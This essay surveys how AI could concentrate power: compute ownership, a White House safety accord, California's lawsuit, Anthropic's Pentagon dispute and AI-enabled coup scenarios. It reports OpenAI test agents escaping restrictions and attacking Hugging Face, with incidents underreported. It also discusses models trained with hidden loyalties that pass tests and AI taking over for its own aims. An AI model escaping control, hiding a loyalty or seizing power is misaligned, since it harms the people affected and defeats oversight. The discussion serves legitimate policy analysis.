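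Chip production is even more concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that Nvidia accounted for 83% of AI chip sales by value in early 2026, and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors. They also attribute more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power to Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone, whereas Epoch AI attributes that share to all five companies combined.

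Few newcomers can afford to compete. Training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, cost an estimated $480 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's overview for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best downloadable models, which come from Chinese developers, are some months behind.

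The industry has few owners, but no single company controls it. The leading developers do not use most of the world's AI computing power, though Epoch AI thinks their share may grow a great deal within a few years.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page agreement that calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

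The accord set no deadlines, so the companies agreed on some in December. By the end of that month, each is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). A company could therefore keep its promise to hire an auditor even if no audit ever appeared.

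Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five largest owners of AI computing power, have not signed the accord. The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

The public cannot see all of the government's other arrangements with the companies. A June 2026 executive order led to a voluntary framework under which federal officials review advanced models. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, objecting to a confidential process that gave the government priority access (ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Confidentiality may protect trade secrets and details of dangerous capabilities, but it also keeps voters from judging how good the reviews are.

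### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California is asking a court to require what the accord leaves voluntary. In July 2026, about 700 experimental OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

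Bonta also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted losing control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents but had publicly disclosed only 27. In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that its models had escaped their restrictions and said it was isolating its tests better and monitoring them more closely.

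The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, OpenAI and the foundation that controls it. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company that was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations differently, for instance by the number of customers OpenAI misled. The state has also requested court orders, which probably matter more than the penalties because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models. The lawsuit does not require OpenAI to make those changes until a judge grants the orders.

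Californians elect their attorney general, so the case gives voters some indirect influence over a company whose executives they cannot remove. Cases like this could also give voluntary promises some legal force. If a company publicly promises an audit and never gets one, a state may be able to argue that the company deceived its customers.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the US military on condition that nobody used them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company's products a risk to the department's supply chain. Three days later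 his department ordered their removal within 180 days (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)).

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts and got opposite results. In August, federal judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She struck down a designation made under one law, and blocked Trump's government-wide ban and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a designation made under another law. The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a restricted model might shut down during a military operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

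In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would let the government punish companies for refusing its demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

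Unlike the accord, these rulings bind both sides. But ordinary people took no part in the dispute between the company and the government department. Hegseth's supporters can fairly say that an elected government, not a private company, should decide how to defend the country. Anthropic's supporters can answer that its conditions protected citizens from surveillance that Congress had not clearly forbidden.

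Anthropic's refusal gave it little leverage because the government could buy AI elsewhere. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has lost it billions of dollars in business, which gives other suppliers a strong reason not to refuse.

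### Boards, shareholders and employees

A company's board can legally dismiss its chief executive but may be unable to enforce the decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he was reinstated, and he returned within five days, with most of the board replaced. The employees had leverage because OpenAI could not run without them. Employees will have less leverage at a company that automates its own research.

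Shareholders have votes in proportion to their shares. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold a majority at its parent company, so other investors cannot outvote them. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked plans for a stock market listing set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. At $2 trillion, $2,000 of shares would be one-billionth of the company. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic can choose most of the company's directors, which may restrain investors, but the public does not choose the trustees.

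### Petitions, consultations and polls

Public statements about AI are not binding. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI developers to stop training more powerful systems for six months. It gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading developer stopped. An October 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything) until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Such statements can still help people find out how many others share their worries, as early environmental rallies did in the Soviet Union.

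Companies have also experimented with asking the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company trained an experimental model on the public's rules and later added a principle on disability to its own. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people from several countries to judge its models' answers, and revised some of its guidance.

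These consultations had some effect, so they gave participants slightly more than a right to comment. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to accept. They asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether to build a more powerful one or who should control it.

In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, and nearly six in ten said they had little or none. The question was about people's own lives, so some may have been thinking of their phone or their employer rather than decisions at OpenAI. The feeling of having little control is also too common to explain why only some people protest. Opponents of data centres have been much more active than most people, and they often have a local vote they could win.

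### How AI could help a small group take power

The checks described so far assume that governments will still hold elections and obey courts. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could let a few people, or even one, overthrow such a government. They think leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try, and could succeed even in an established democracy. They reason that even dictators rely on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, as some did during the Soviet coup attempt of August 1991, whereas AI systems might not refuse.

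A plot that needs fewer people is less likely to be stopped by someone refusing to take part. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that everyone cooperates is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With ten people, it is about 82%. Real refusals aren't independent, because people watch what others do, but a plot with fewer participants still has an advantage.

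AI could reduce the number of independent decisions much further, since thousands of copies of one model may all respond to an order in the same way. This could also work against the plotters, because every copy will refuse illegal orders if the developers have reliably trained the model to do so. The danger therefore depends heavily on whom the AI obeys and who can change that.

A government might openly train military AI to obey its leader instead of the law. Someone with access to the training process might give a system a hidden loyalty to one person or group, so that it behaved normally in tests but served them in important situations. Researchers have trained models with hidden objectives, although these have so far been basic and easy to detect. If AI systems helped build later ones, they might pass on a hidden loyalty to them.

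The third danger is that one developer gains a decisive lead. A developer whose AI could do AI research might improve its systems much faster than competitors, and only a few people inside the company or government might have access to the improved systems. Hadshar compares the AI workforce this could provide with the 130,000 people the Manhattan Project employed at its peak. A leader who needs that many people has to persuade them that the project is at least acceptable.

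Small groups have seized governments before. Hadshar notes that 60 soldiers carried out the 1967 coup in Dahomey, now Benin, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. These cases show that very few people can start a coup, but both coups also depended on much larger forces choosing not to stop them. They are weaker evidence that a small group could overcome united opposition in a large, rich democracy, where coups almost never happen.

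### Taking power without a coup

80,000 Hours also describes ways a group could become dominant without a coup. People might lose their leverage as taxpayers, as Kulveit and colleagues also expect, and technology might change so quickly that elections held every few years would come too late to matter.

In a more extreme case, one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose a country with a quarter of the world economy grows by 30% a year while everyone else grows by 3%. It would have half of the world economy after about five years and 99% after about 25. This would require a huge and lasting difference in growth, and the leader would have to keep its technology from spreading and give up some of the benefits of trade. Hadshar regards the scenario as speculative.

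People might fail to resist because they do not understand what is happening. AI advisers could favour the companies that built them, and a company could use AI to lobby each legislator individually. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the overview, Hadshar suspects this danger may be among the most important, but says she found surprisingly little research on how it would happen. Researchers disagree about whether to worry more about a company's chief executive or a head of state, and about whether a thousand people with unchecked power would be much better than one.

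### Amodei's warning

Some of the strongest warnings come from people who run AI companies. In January 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei listed AI-enabled global totalitarianism among five major risks, and he wanted export controls on advanced chips and legal limits on surveillance (Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*). In his view, people are about to receive "almost unimaginable power" (Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). A month later he told an interviewer that he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power had gathered in his industry "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

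The obvious objection is that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, adds to the concentration of control. Quartz described his essay as a warning delivered "from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei replies that calling one's own products dangerous is poor marketing. He and his co-founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but that would not reduce their control over what Anthropic builds.

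Whether Anthropic makes concentration worse depends partly on what would happen without it. If it closed, its customers might move to OpenAI and Google, leaving even fewer leading companies. But a third serious competitor gives the other two more reason to hurry, and every company in a race can say that its rivals would carry on without it. Amodei's warning could be right despite his interests, but those interests are a good reason to want checks he does not control.

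### Whether such a regime would be unstable

The forecasts describe a loss of influence more complete than in any historical case, yet they do not clearly predict unrest. Attempts to seize power could cause great violence. If an attempt half succeeded, parts of the army or government might fight one another, each with its own AI systems. People who expected a rival to seize power might also try to seize it first. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* warned that plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power while few people could restrain it, so an AI with its own aims could take over instead.

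Other countries would also have reasons to act before a rival's lead became decisive. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI, and that fear of sabotage might deter such attempts. The historical evidence for this is mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear program before its first atomic bomb test in 1949. Governments may also fail to notice how far ahead a rival is until it is too late to act.

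A public revolt would have its best chance while the regime still needed human workers and soldiers. Revolt has not been the main threat to most dictators, however. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. About two-thirds fell to insiders, such as generals and ministers, and only about one in nine to a popular uprising. An AI workforce could be especially useful to a dictator because it could replace many of those insiders. Stead and Hobbs make a similar point about company leaders, who now depend on boards and senior executives.

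Rulers' old age and foreign enemies have also ended many regimes. Hadshar suggests that AI could keep enforcing a ruler's values after the ruler's death, and that a government that dominated the world would have no foreign rivals. Society might then be calm even if people had not consented to their government.

But a regime like this would need extremely reliable AI. Its systems would have to interpret a dead ruler's wishes correctly for decades, through repeated upgrades and in situations the ruler never imagined. Developers in 2026 cannot do anything close to this, as OpenAI's many admitted losses of control show. Rulers who share power might also quarrel over who commands the AI, and a fault in a system used everywhere could disable the whole government at once. A violent struggle for power would require fewer technical advances than permanent rule, so the forecast of a struggle deserves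 more confidence.

### Reasons to doubt the forecasts

Power may also stay spread out. If several companies have similar AI, none can dictate terms, and customers can switch between them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it even harder for a few companies to keep capabilities to themselves.

Open models offer less protection against concentrated control of AI when progress is faster. Suppose open models are six months behind the leader. If the leader's capability, by some measure, doubles every six months, it is twice as capable as the open models. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same delay makes it 64 times as capable. Running an open model on a large scale also requires chips, most of which still belong to a few companies.

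Concentration alone does not show that a catastrophe is coming. Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only if AI enables a small group to gain power, the group severely disempowers most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can reverse it. Figures on chip ownership mainly help show whether a group could gain that power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that evidence for one step in a path to disaster does not establish the others. Voters, courts and rival businesses would also resist a takeover, since most people who are powerful today would lose out.

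Some people doubt that concentrated power would be so bad. AI might create enough wealth for everyone to live well, and a ruler who could not lose power would have less reason to torture dissidents. One reader of Hadshar's post argued that personal luxuries soon lose their appeal, so even selfish rulers would eventually spend most of their resources on others. Rulers who hardly need their citizens' work have been generous in Kuwait but not in Equatorial Guinea. Hadshar replies that nothing would stop secure rulers from changing their minds, and people they mistreated would have no remedy.

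### Safeguards and what they cost

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share their most advanced models with several outside parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI and to buy critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that no one supplier could disable or control them all. The Department of War already has several suppliers, but having several does little to restrain the department if each must allow any lawful use of its systems.

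Hadshar also proposes training AI to follow the law, protecting employees who report wrongdoing and building data centres in democracies outside the United States. Better security inside AI companies would make it harder for anyone to tamper with a model. The outside auditors promised under the accord could help with several of these tasks, but only if the companies gave them enough access to find a hidden loyalty.

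Almost every safeguard moves power to someone else. Closer government oversight, for example, makes it harder for a company to seize power but may make it easier for officials to do so. Publicising the danger could also prompt ambitious people to seize power, or start the scramble for it that the safeguards are meant to prevent. Hadshar therefore prefers measures that are hard to abuse, such as publishing what AI systems can do and how their owners use them.

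Spreading powerful AI as widely as possible would make it harder for one group to dominate, but would also let many more people use AI to cause harm. Amodei's essay warns about both totalitarian governments and individuals or small groups making biological and cyber weapons. A single developer with no rivals could spend more time on safety and keep dangerous systems out of most people's hands. This is the best argument for some concentration, but it assumes that the developer can be trusted and can prevent the theft of its systems.

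Hadshar suggests sharing AI capabilities widely when they are safe, and otherwise only with several trusted groups, such as legislators and auditors. Another reader of her post preferred banning superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. Hadshar answered that less capable AI might already be enough to concentrate power dangerously, so a ban would have to begin soon and cover much more than superintelligence.
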